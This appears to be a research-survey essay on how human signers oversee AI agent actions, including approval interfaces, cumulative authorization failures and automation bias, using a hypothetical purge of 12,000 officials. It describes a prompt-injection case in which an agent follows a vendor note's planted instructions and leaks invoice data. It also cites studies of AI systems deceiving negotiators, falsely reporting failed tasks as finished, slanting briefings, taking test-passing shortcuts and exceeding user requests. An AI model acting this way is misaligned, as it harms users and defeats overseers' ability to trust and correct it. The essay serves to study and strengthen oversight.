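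The stolen funds were in wallets that pay customers automatically. Donnelly (2026) reports in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that nobody stole Binance's keys, and that its own systems signed whatever the attackers wrote. One of the wallets had sent nearly 19 million payments, more than any group of people could have read. Nobody was checking the payments on a screen, so a better screen would have made no difference.

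Like the Bybit theft, the biggest single loss at Binance, about $2.5 billion, began with a signature that handed over control of a wallet instead of making a payment. Software can detect this kind of operation without inferring anyone's intentions, so both companies could have required a separate, slower procedure for it, whether people or machines signed the ordinary payments.

### From money transfers to government orders

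*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes such a procedure for exchanges. Independent signers each decode the exact bytes of a withdrawal instead of relying on a shared display, and operations like the one at Bybit follow a separate path. A government could adopt both ideas. If the signers in the case of the 12,000 officials all read the order on one supplier's page, whoever controls that page can deceive the whole quorum. The separate path would cover orders that change who may sign, how many signatures are needed, or whose instructions the AI system follows, because one mistaken approval of such an order could make every later approval unnecessary.

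Comparing digests is harder to apply in other settings. Bybit's executives knew beforehand how much ether should move and where, but a signer in a ministry may first learn of an action from the request itself. She would need an independent source to check it against, such as the written decision or a list from the personnel office.

An Ethereum transaction is also an exact instruction to a public program, so any computer can decode it and get the same result. An order in ordinary language can produce different results, so the digest would have to cover the actual names, as with the changing risk list.

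Mistakes may also take longer to discover. Bybit knew within half an hour because the money was missing. If 12,000 officials lose their access, the ministry will receive complaints whether or not the suspension was justified.

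## Can signers judge an action that is shown truthfully?

Signers can be unable to judge an action even when the screen shows the exact command, and one reason is technical language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. Such people have to judge whether an action spends money, publishes something or opens private data, and the names of an agent's tools often don't make that clear. Plain language doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In one of Yan's three approval designs, participants first set rules for categories such as "spend money" and "delete something". The agent still carried out 148 actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

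An action's effects may also occur where the signer can't see them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give AI agents. The practitioners often understood an agent through what they could observe and review, such as its outputs and logs, and were less sure how it used data or what else it did behind the scenes. They still had to decide on its permissions. In the case of the 12,000 officials, the signers would see a list of accounts, but the effects might occur at a benefits office that can no longer release payments.

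### An ordinary email with the wrong attachment

Better wording could help with both problems. It does much less when the requested action looks harmless by itself and does damage only in combination with earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure and give an example:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only.
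2. The agent reads a note from a vendor, in which an attacker has planted instructions.
3. Following those instructions, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

An agent asks to email a file to an auditor. The agent is allowed to use email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so a signer can check every detail of the request on a trusted display and find nothing wrong. Effect binding doesn't help, because the agent will send exactly the file it asked to send.

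To expose the problem, someone has to know where the file came from. Hossain and colleagues' system has a recorder, which the agent cannot alter, that logs every operation. It also keeps a lineage L for each file, meaning the set of everything the file descends from. If the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

The new file inherits the whole ancestry of its inputs, so the agent can't hide the origin of the invoice rows by renaming or reformatting them. Before the email goes out, a monitor compares its effect with the user's restriction. It returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, "violation" if the effect breaks the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. The monitor also has to check how the agent derived the file, because a legitimate total descends from the raw rows too.

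The signer doesn't see this verdict. The approval screen, which Hossain and colleagues call a Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact transfer. It also has one statement, just above the buttons, that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The signer can open the logged events behind that statement and has to decide whether the transfer conflicts with "summary totals only".

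### The same problem with 12,000 officials

Suppose the government's AI system is allowed to assess officials only on security incidents. In March it imports trade union membership records to process payroll deductions. In April it recalculates every official's risk score from all the data it holds. In May it asks to suspend everyone who scores above 80. The signers see 12,000 real accounts with correctly calculated scores. The order is improper because the April calculation used union membership. The signers could learn this only from a record of how the system produced the scores.

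Lineage reveals this because data passed from each step to the next, but it would help less if only the effects were connected. For example, the signers might have approved two sensible requests in earlier weeks, one that moved appeals against suspension to an online form and one that let temporary staff certify election results. After the suspension, the 12,000 can't reach the form, and their replacements can certify the election. No file links the three requests, so to see the connection, a signer has to remember the earlier two or the screen has to list recent approvals that affect the same people and offices.

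The monitor also needs a restriction to compare actions with. Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had the user's restriction. Without the restriction, it caught 30, and false alerts tripled. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for a specific rule. The user wrote that rule in the invoice example, but if a senior official ordered a purge, the rule would have to come from someone else, such as a legislature or a court.

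### What 80 people approved

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, with up to 12 steps each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. Each of the four interfaces had 20 users:

- The ordinary prompt gave a short description of the action.
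- The detailed prompt added the exact particulars, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log added the user's original restriction and every earlier event, in order of time.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log, but connected them and stated the combined consequence.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
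|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the ordinary prompt to 75.8% with the ledger. The false refusal rate also rose, from 8.3% to 14.2%, and decisions took twice as long.

Most of the improvement came from more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points in all, and 22.5 of those points came between the ordinary prompt and the log. The exact details of the action account for 11.7 of the 22.5, and the restriction and the history together account for the other 10.8. Because the log introduced the restriction and the history at the same time, the experiment can't show how much a reminder of the restriction alone would have achieved.

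The remaining 8.3 points came from organizing the same facts better, and this part is uncertain. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points. The 95% interval for the change in unsafe approvals ran from -19.7 to +3.8 points, so the ledger is probably better than the log but may make no difference or do slightly worse. The evidence that the ledger saves time, about five seconds per decision, is a little stronger.

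The ledger gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Ledger users and log users each approved 7 of 30 such requests. That rate is close to the average for ledger users, so these cases weren't unusually hard for them, but a summary of the connections should have helped most here. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for a long chain, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. The sample is too small to conclude much more.

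The volunteers were unpaid, came from social media and had nothing at stake. Professional signers might be more careful, although they would rarely face a workload in which half the requests are bad. The experiment also used only correct consequence statements, so it didn't test what people do when a statement is wrong. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, it raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, which means a working system would leave some consequences off the screen.

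### Confidence without accuracy

People who used the ledger had a slightly more realistic idea of their own accuracy than people who used the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect from a similar aid. The agent in that study browses the web and displays a trace, a running account of its steps. In one task, it calculated how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of those ten, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three of the six participants noticed.

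The researchers then built a new display that listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the agent's assumptions. Each item linked to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve people judged some answers with this display and others with the ordinary trace. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% without it, a negligible difference in so small a group. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it.

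Participants often checked the parts where right and wrong are obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suspect that the green check marks misled participants, since some marked requirements that the agent had wrongly reported as met. The ledger shows a consequence and lets the reader judge it, which might explain why it didn't produce the same false confidence, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

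An earlier comparison by the same team suggests showing signers a list of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognized 65% of wrong answers with such a list and 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps, although the tasks weren't the same. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. A signer in the ministry could make the same mistake. The steps from incident reports to risk scores to a list of names may look sensible but depend on the assumption that two failed logins make someone a security risk. The briefing should state that assumption separately.

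### How much expertise helps

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, though the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

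Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 cases, but only 35 cases included a targeted check that produced evidence capable of exposing the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five of the 35. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. A record that a signer opened the file and ran a test is therefore weak evidence of an informed decision.

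Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

Fieldwork shows why knowledge of the subject matters. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on its own routine work. One agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and off by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

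The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that can occur when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that starts at one. Every label shifts by one video frame, but the resulting plot still looks plausible. The same error in a personnel file could give each official the next person's risk score. The signers would see 12,000 plausible scores, with real names and the correct total.

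People seem to trust an agent more readily when they know too little to check its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them highly experienced and 12 of them from the researchers' own company. One said they had to trust the model when it used a software library they didn't know. Another had released a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

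### Specialists, smaller actions or refusal

If signers lack the expertise to judge an action, the obvious answer is to find signers who have it. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations in high-stakes settings specify which expertise a reviewer needs. The programmers' results suggest choosing signers for their knowledge of the subject, not their familiarity with AI. A specialist also knows what to look for. The lead researcher at the fly laboratory first checks whether the left and right legs alternate in the plot, as they do when a fly walks. If they don't, something is wrong with the analysis.

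Using specialists solves only part of the problem. Even the advanced programmers left 43% of the hidden defects in place. Judging the suspension of 12,000 officials also takes several kinds of knowledge. A network engineer can say what the command disconnects, a statistician whether the risk score means anything, and an election official what happens if the commission is offline for a week. Unless they share their findings, none of them will understand the whole order. Each indispensable specialist would also need a veto, or the other signers could outvote the only statistician.

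Signers' skills may also fade. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated systems erodes the abilities that oversight requires. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described having only a surface understanding of code that the agent had written. A statistician who only signs off on risk scores, and no longer builds or tests them, may eventually lose the expertise needed to judge them.

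Another answer is to make each action small enough to understand. The order could become 120 requests of 100 names each. A signer could then check a whole request in one sitting, although checking all 120 would take as long as checking the original list. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers split up large tasks because the pieces were easier to understand and test. These developers rarely watched the agent work, and the researchers think the small tasks made watching seem unnecessary.

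Smaller actions also make cumulative failures more likely. Every step in the invoice example was small. If signers approve 100 suspensions at a time, nobody decides whether the government should suspend 12,000 people. Preventing this would require limiting the combined effect of permitted actions, for instance by requiring a separate decision once suspensions exceed 5% of any office. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which reviews 89 sources, lists such "aggregation bounds" among the main unresolved gaps. Splitting an order also creates more requests, which can tire the signers. It works best when each part is a real stage, so that the signers can suspend the 40 people with strong evidence against them and see what an investigation finds before they consider anyone else.

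The remaining option is to refuse whatever the signers can't judge. Hossain and colleagues tested a software version of this rule, in which a monitor blocked every violation it detected and every action whose history was incomplete. They ran two small language models as agents on 120 malicious tasks each. Unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, while each model completed only four fewer of 120 sound tasks. When part of the record was missing, the share of sound tasks completed dropped to 76.7%. An organization that refuses by default will therefore block more sound work if it keeps poor records.

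Human signers need a way to say that they don't have enough information to decide. In one study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues let participants choose "insufficient information to confirm" as well as yes or no. In a quorum, that choice should count as a missing approval and send the request back with a note of what the signer needs to know. Otherwise an unsure signer has to either approve the action or accuse the requester without proof.

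Refusal by default is the only one of these answers that still protects anyone when no signer understands the action. Specialists and smaller actions mainly reduce how often signers need it. Software can also check whatever requires no judgement, such as whether every name on the list belongs to a current employee. But refusing isn't always safe. If a foreign intelligence service really had taken over thousands of accounts, a week's delay could be worse than a few mistaken suspensions. The signers could then approve a narrower measure they understand, such as a 24-hour block on logins from abroad, and refuse the rest until someone can explain it.

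## What happens when an AI writes the briefing?

A trusted card can count the 12,000 accounts and look up their departments, but it can't explain why the official gave the order or assess the evidence. For those tasks, a ministry would probably use a language model, quite possibly the same AI system that is requesting approval. The signers then depend on what the model includes in its summary, which can determine their decision even if every sentence in it is true.

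### Two accurate briefings

Suppose intruders have taken over the accounts of 40 of the 12,000 officials. The other 11,960 have had at least two failed logins in the past year. The list includes 310 of the electoral commission's 420 staff, and an election is three weeks away. The civil service employs 400,000 people, and administrators can review 200 accounts a day. The AI system could send the signers this security briefing:

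> Intruders have taken over 40 government accounts. The system has found warning signs on 11,960 more and rates all 12,000 as high risk. The order suspends these accounts, which belong to 3% of the civil service, until administrators have reviewed them. An account can be working again within minutes of passing review.

It could also send them this election briefing:

> The order would cut off 310 of the electoral commission's 420 staff three weeks before an election. For 11,960 of the 12,000 officials, the only evidence is two or more failed logins in a year. Nobody has measured how often the system's risk rating is right. Reviews would take twelve weeks. Suspending only the 40 accounts that intruders control would deal with every confirmed intrusion.

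Both briefings would pass a fact-check, but a signer who read only the security briefing would probably approve, and one who read only the election briefing would probably refuse.

The security briefing omits the election and the option of suspending only 40 people. It opens with the confirmed intrusions, so readers already have intruders in mind when they reach the other 11,960 accounts. It compares the 12,000 people on the list with the whole civil service, of which they are 3%, rather than with the electoral commission, which would lose 74% of its staff. It calls two failed logins "warning signs", which is vaguer and sounds worse. It also states the risk rating confidently, though nobody has tested it.

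The election briefing is slanted too. It mentions the intrusions only in its last sentence, so a hurried signer might not realize that the government is under attack.

An AI system might write a misleading security briefing because it summarizes badly, because the requester asked it a loaded question, or because it favours the requester over the signers. There is a different kind of evidence for each cause.

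### Summaries that claim too much

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases.

Such errors often come from leaving out a detail that limits a finding. In the ministry, "failed logins preceded an intrusion at one tax office last year" might become "failed logins indicate intrusions." Dropping a qualification usually makes evidence look stronger, so even an honest omission tends to help whoever wants the action approved.

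These models are old, and current ones may do better. But the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the earlier ones, so general progress doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A US court case shows how a requester can shape an AI's answer. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. The judge in the resulting lawsuits reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and depositions (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

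NEH staff had rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the new administration wanted to stop funding. Justin Fox, of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated as unconnected. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, followed by an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

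The words "at all" probably mattered a great deal, since most research on history or culture has some connection to a group of people. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the work would give insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. If Fox had asked whether promoting DEI was a project's main purpose, the same model might well have cleared both. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied reasons to satisfy him. That is conjecture, and the question's wording alone might explain many of the answers.

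Fox labelled these answers "DEI rationales" and merged them with the staff's own ratings, and the lists went to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. He noticed some problems anyway. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that nothing justified cancelling a project whose rationale showed no DEI component. In a later deposition, he said that one rationale, about digitizing old books with movable flaps, mischaracterized the grant.

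McMahon found that McDonald had no real say in the terminations. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendations, and DOGE staff sent the termination notices and typed his signature on them. So the rationales did not trick him into signing, and a better briefing would probably not have saved the grants. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that McMahon declared the terminations unlawful in May 2026 and blocked the government from carrying them out.

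The case does show how the answer to a loaded question can look like an official reason when the question is left out. A "yes" on the list meant only that ChatGPT had found some connection to DEI, but it looked like a finding that the grant promoted DEI. The 27 documents the government first submitted to the court didn't mention AI either. The use of AI came to light in another 3,700 documents and in testimony, after McMahon ordered the government to complete the record.

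The same thing could happen with the 12,000 officials. If the senior official asks the AI system for everyone who shows any sign of being a security risk, a list of 12,000 may be an accurate answer. The signers need to see the question and who asked it along with the list.

### An AI that takes one side

An AI system may also slant a briefing because it is acting for the requester. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) had language models negotiate as sellers who knew something unfavourable that the buyer didn't. Every model sometimes deceived buyers, and even the most honest pairing produced 83 instances of deception. Sellers have a motive to hide defects, and an AI system instructed to get an order carried out is in a similar position towards the people who can block it.

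*Trilemma* (2026) simulated a group of employees, each with an AI agent acting for them, and some of the agents deceived others in the group. Many agents also seemed to suspect that the people or the data weren't real. These suspicious agents deceived others in 34 cases, 14 with a false claim and 20 through misdirection. Someone checking only for false statements would probably have missed those 20. For the two agents examined most closely, suspicion made no difference to whether or how they deceived others, which slightly weakens the objection that models deceive only because they recognize a test.

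*AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models under pressure in 477 task variants and compared what the agents reported with what they had done. Most models made false claims, such as reporting that they had finished a task that had failed, more often than they concealed information or equivocated. Some reports left out limitations the agent knew about. Deception was most common when a tool or file was corrupted or when an instruction came from someone in authority, as an order from a senior official would.

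In all three experiments, the researchers gave the models a side to take or a reason to deceive. The results show that models will often mislead people under those conditions, but they don't show how often a government system would do so in ordinary use. They also don't cover a model that somebody has secretly trained to be loyal to one leader, the case that would matter most in a purge.

### Whether people notice

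*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent they are working with misleads them. The researchers recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users, and gave each person three of nine tasks. In one task, participants acted as hiring managers and asked an agent to choose the best candidate from several CVs, but a hidden instruction skewed the ranking. In another, the agent inflated the price of one travel option to steer the user towards a different company. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual.

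Among participants who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly described the attack. Before the tasks, 76% said they often check what an AI tells them.

In the group with the single warning, technical professionals noticed problems slightly less often than other participants (6.8% compared with 9.6%). Li and colleagues call this an expert's paradox, but the difference is a handful of people and could easily be due to chance. The group sizes are also unclear, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

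The participants were trying to finish a task, and nobody had asked them to look for deception. Signers are supposed to look for it, so they might do better. But people also do badly when they know that an agent is lying. In *RogueAI* (2026), players questioned AI agents to identify the deceptive one. They succeeded in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%, when guessing would have given 50%. Players who used all eight questions did no better. A signer who distrusts a briefing will therefore probably learn little by questioning the AI that wrote it, unless she can check the answers against something else.

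### What written reasons add

Briefings often recommend a decision and give reasons for it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 field experiment that measured the effect of adding reasons to a recommendation. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, including 72 experts, decided which of 48 health projects should advance to the next round. Each worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

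Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a project. When the AI recommended failing a project on objective criteria, including a rationale made no significant difference. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale, and this held for experts as much as for everyone else. A signer deciding whether suspending 12,000 people is proportionate to the threat is making a subjective judgment.

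Lane and colleagues stress that such a rationale doesn't show how the model reached its recommendation. The model generates both in the same way, and the rationale is plausible text that fits the recommendation.

More deference would be welcome if it led to better decisions. A later paper by the same team, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covered 3,002 decisions and found that evaluators with AI help outperformed those without it. But recommendations with rationales worked no better than recommendations alone, and the rationales may have led evaluators to reject unconventional projects with high potential. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the research, adds that rationales had the most influence when the AI recommended rejection. Rejecting a project leaves things as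 they are, so people may be harder to persuade when a rationale argues for a drastic action such as a purge, though the experiment didn't test this.

Other experiments also find that explanations make people follow AI advice more often, but their results differ on whether people get better at recognizing bad advice. The table compares *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

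| Experiment | Explanation | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | No | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Yes | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | No | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* | Yes | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The small drop from 40.0% to 37.7% could be chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a worse result. Explanations increased participants' reliance on the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as on its correct ones, with no meaningful gain in accuracy. Without explanations, participants relied more on the correct predictions than on the wrong ones.

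The LSAT may differ because everything a reader needs to check an argument is on the page. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work, including 2023 experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, for the view that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make checking easier. A briefing that reports only "warning signs" on an account gives the signer nothing to check, whereas if it reports failed logins on 3 and 9 March, she can look up both dates in the login records.

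### The case for AI briefings

Participants in the LSAT experiment still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers. But their overall accuracy was 72.5% with AI-written explanations, compared with 55.5% with expert-written explanations and 48.5% with only the AI's answer. If the same were true of signers, banning AI briefings would reduce their understanding.

Without an AI briefing, approvers may get only a raw list of account numbers, or a memo from the requester's own staff, who can leave out the electoral commission as easily as a model can. They rarely get a briefing from a neutral human analyst. A model can check every name against a staff directory in minutes. A ministry can also test the model on a thousand old requests and count what it leaves out, which would be hard to do with a human adviser.

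Briefings may help even when they don't make decisions more accurate. DHInsights, a digital health publication, describes a study in which AI-written explanations didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. A signer who knows she is unsure can ask for more information before signing.

### Checking the briefing

Linking each statement to its source is probably the easiest remedy. In the security briefing, a signer who followed a link from "warning signs" to the failed logins could see how thin the evidence is. No link would lead to the electoral commission, because no sentence mentions it. Links therefore expose false and vague statements but not omissions. Hossain and colleagues warn that even a linked summary like theirs is "a new point of trust". They call for a study to measure whether reviewers notice when summaries are deliberately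 wrong or incomplete.

A second summary from another system can expose an omission. Signers who received both the security briefing and the election briefing would see that each left something out. But two models given the same prompt and case file may omit the same things, and most of the ten models in the study of scientific summaries overgeneralized. Using a different company's model is therefore not enough. The signers' own office should write the second system's prompt, and that system should have direct access to the staff directory and the login records.

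Another possibility is a brief that argues for refusal, which requires its writer to look for whatever the requester left out. Okoone reports that the researchers who ran the experiment with 228 evaluators suggest testing briefs that give reasons both for and against. Their results suggest that a fluent case for rejection may persuade people whether or not it is right, in which case a brief against every request would also cause sound requests to fail. An organization that tries this should measure the false refusal rate as well as the catch rate. A few unnecessary refusals would do little harm compared with a purge that was stopped, but a lot if most of the orders were responses to real attacks.

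Signers should also have access to the raw request, though they may not read it. Fox and Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel without looking at the applications. A signer can at least open 30 records that she, rather than the AI system, has picked at random. There is about a 90% chance that all 30 would show only failed logins, and she would then see how weak the evidence is.

The sample is much worse at showing who is on the list. The chance that it includes anyone from the electoral commission is 1 − (1 − 310/12,000)³⁰, or about 54%, and she couldn't tell from one such name that there are 309 more. She would need a count by office, which the trusted card can give her.

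## Do signers keep checking when nearly every request is sound?

A signer might need half an hour to open 30 records at random, and in a well-run ministry she would usually find nothing wrong. After a few months she may stop opening them.

Signers could fail to check requests for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it against other information, and it can affect even the first request a signer sees. Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. It requires a history of harmless requests, though they could arrive as rarely as once a week. Approval fatigue depends on the number of requests, so a signer who receives 200 in one morning may have it by lunchtime. A rest or a shorter queue should help with fatigue, but probably not much with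 automation bias or habituation.

### An unreliable aid in a flight simulator

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it. A signer makes an error of omission if she overlooks the electoral commission because the briefing doesn't mention it. She makes an error of commission if she approves because the system rates all 12,000 officials as high risk, even though the login records beside the rating show only a few mistyped passwords.

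In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both in an experiment with 80 students. The students followed a moving target with a joystick and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

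Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although accurate instruments were visible on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that its directives were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Since they already believed that it made mistakes, telling signers that an AI system makes mistakes may change little. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up experiment, working in pairs didn't help.

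Even so, students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. That makes the aid a good choice for routine monitoring but a worse one for a quorum, because it did harm when the requester was wrong, and a quorum exists largely for those cases.

The joystick task probably contributed to the complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automation for their attention. A senior official who signs requests between meetings also has competing tasks, although she can usually spend more than a few seconds on each request.

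### Doctors who receive AI advice

Experiments with medical AI have found the same bias in experts, but estimates of its size vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

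Training in AI doesn't seem to prevent this. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions one group received, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group that received error-free suggestions.

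*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. Medical experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample on their own and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right. But making their own estimates first may well have protected the experts. Time pressure didn't make them give in to wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

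*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians simply adopted AI-written assessments. The notes of physicians who received the assessments were almost impossible to tell apart from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how the physicians would have treated a wrong assessment.

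The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Because the results differ so much, a percentage measured on mammograms is not a reliable estimate for government orders. The models in these experiments were also weaker than current ones, or simulated. Better models should give wrong advice less often, but people are bad at catching rare errors.

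### Why people miss rare faults

In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn.

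Part of the explanation is that missing a larger share of faults can be the right policy when faults are rare. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, treats a person's ability to tell good from bad separately from how readily she says "bad".

Suppose each request makes the signer suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for sound requests and at d′, her sensitivity, for bad ones. The curves overlap, so some sound requests look worse to her than some bad ones. She refuses a request when her suspicion exceeds a threshold t. If she lowers t, she catches more bad requests but also refuses more sound ones.

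To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, she should refuse when her degree of suspicion is more than β times as common among bad requests as among sound ones, where

β = (share of sound requests ÷ share of bad requests) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval).

For these bell curves, the best threshold is

t = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′.

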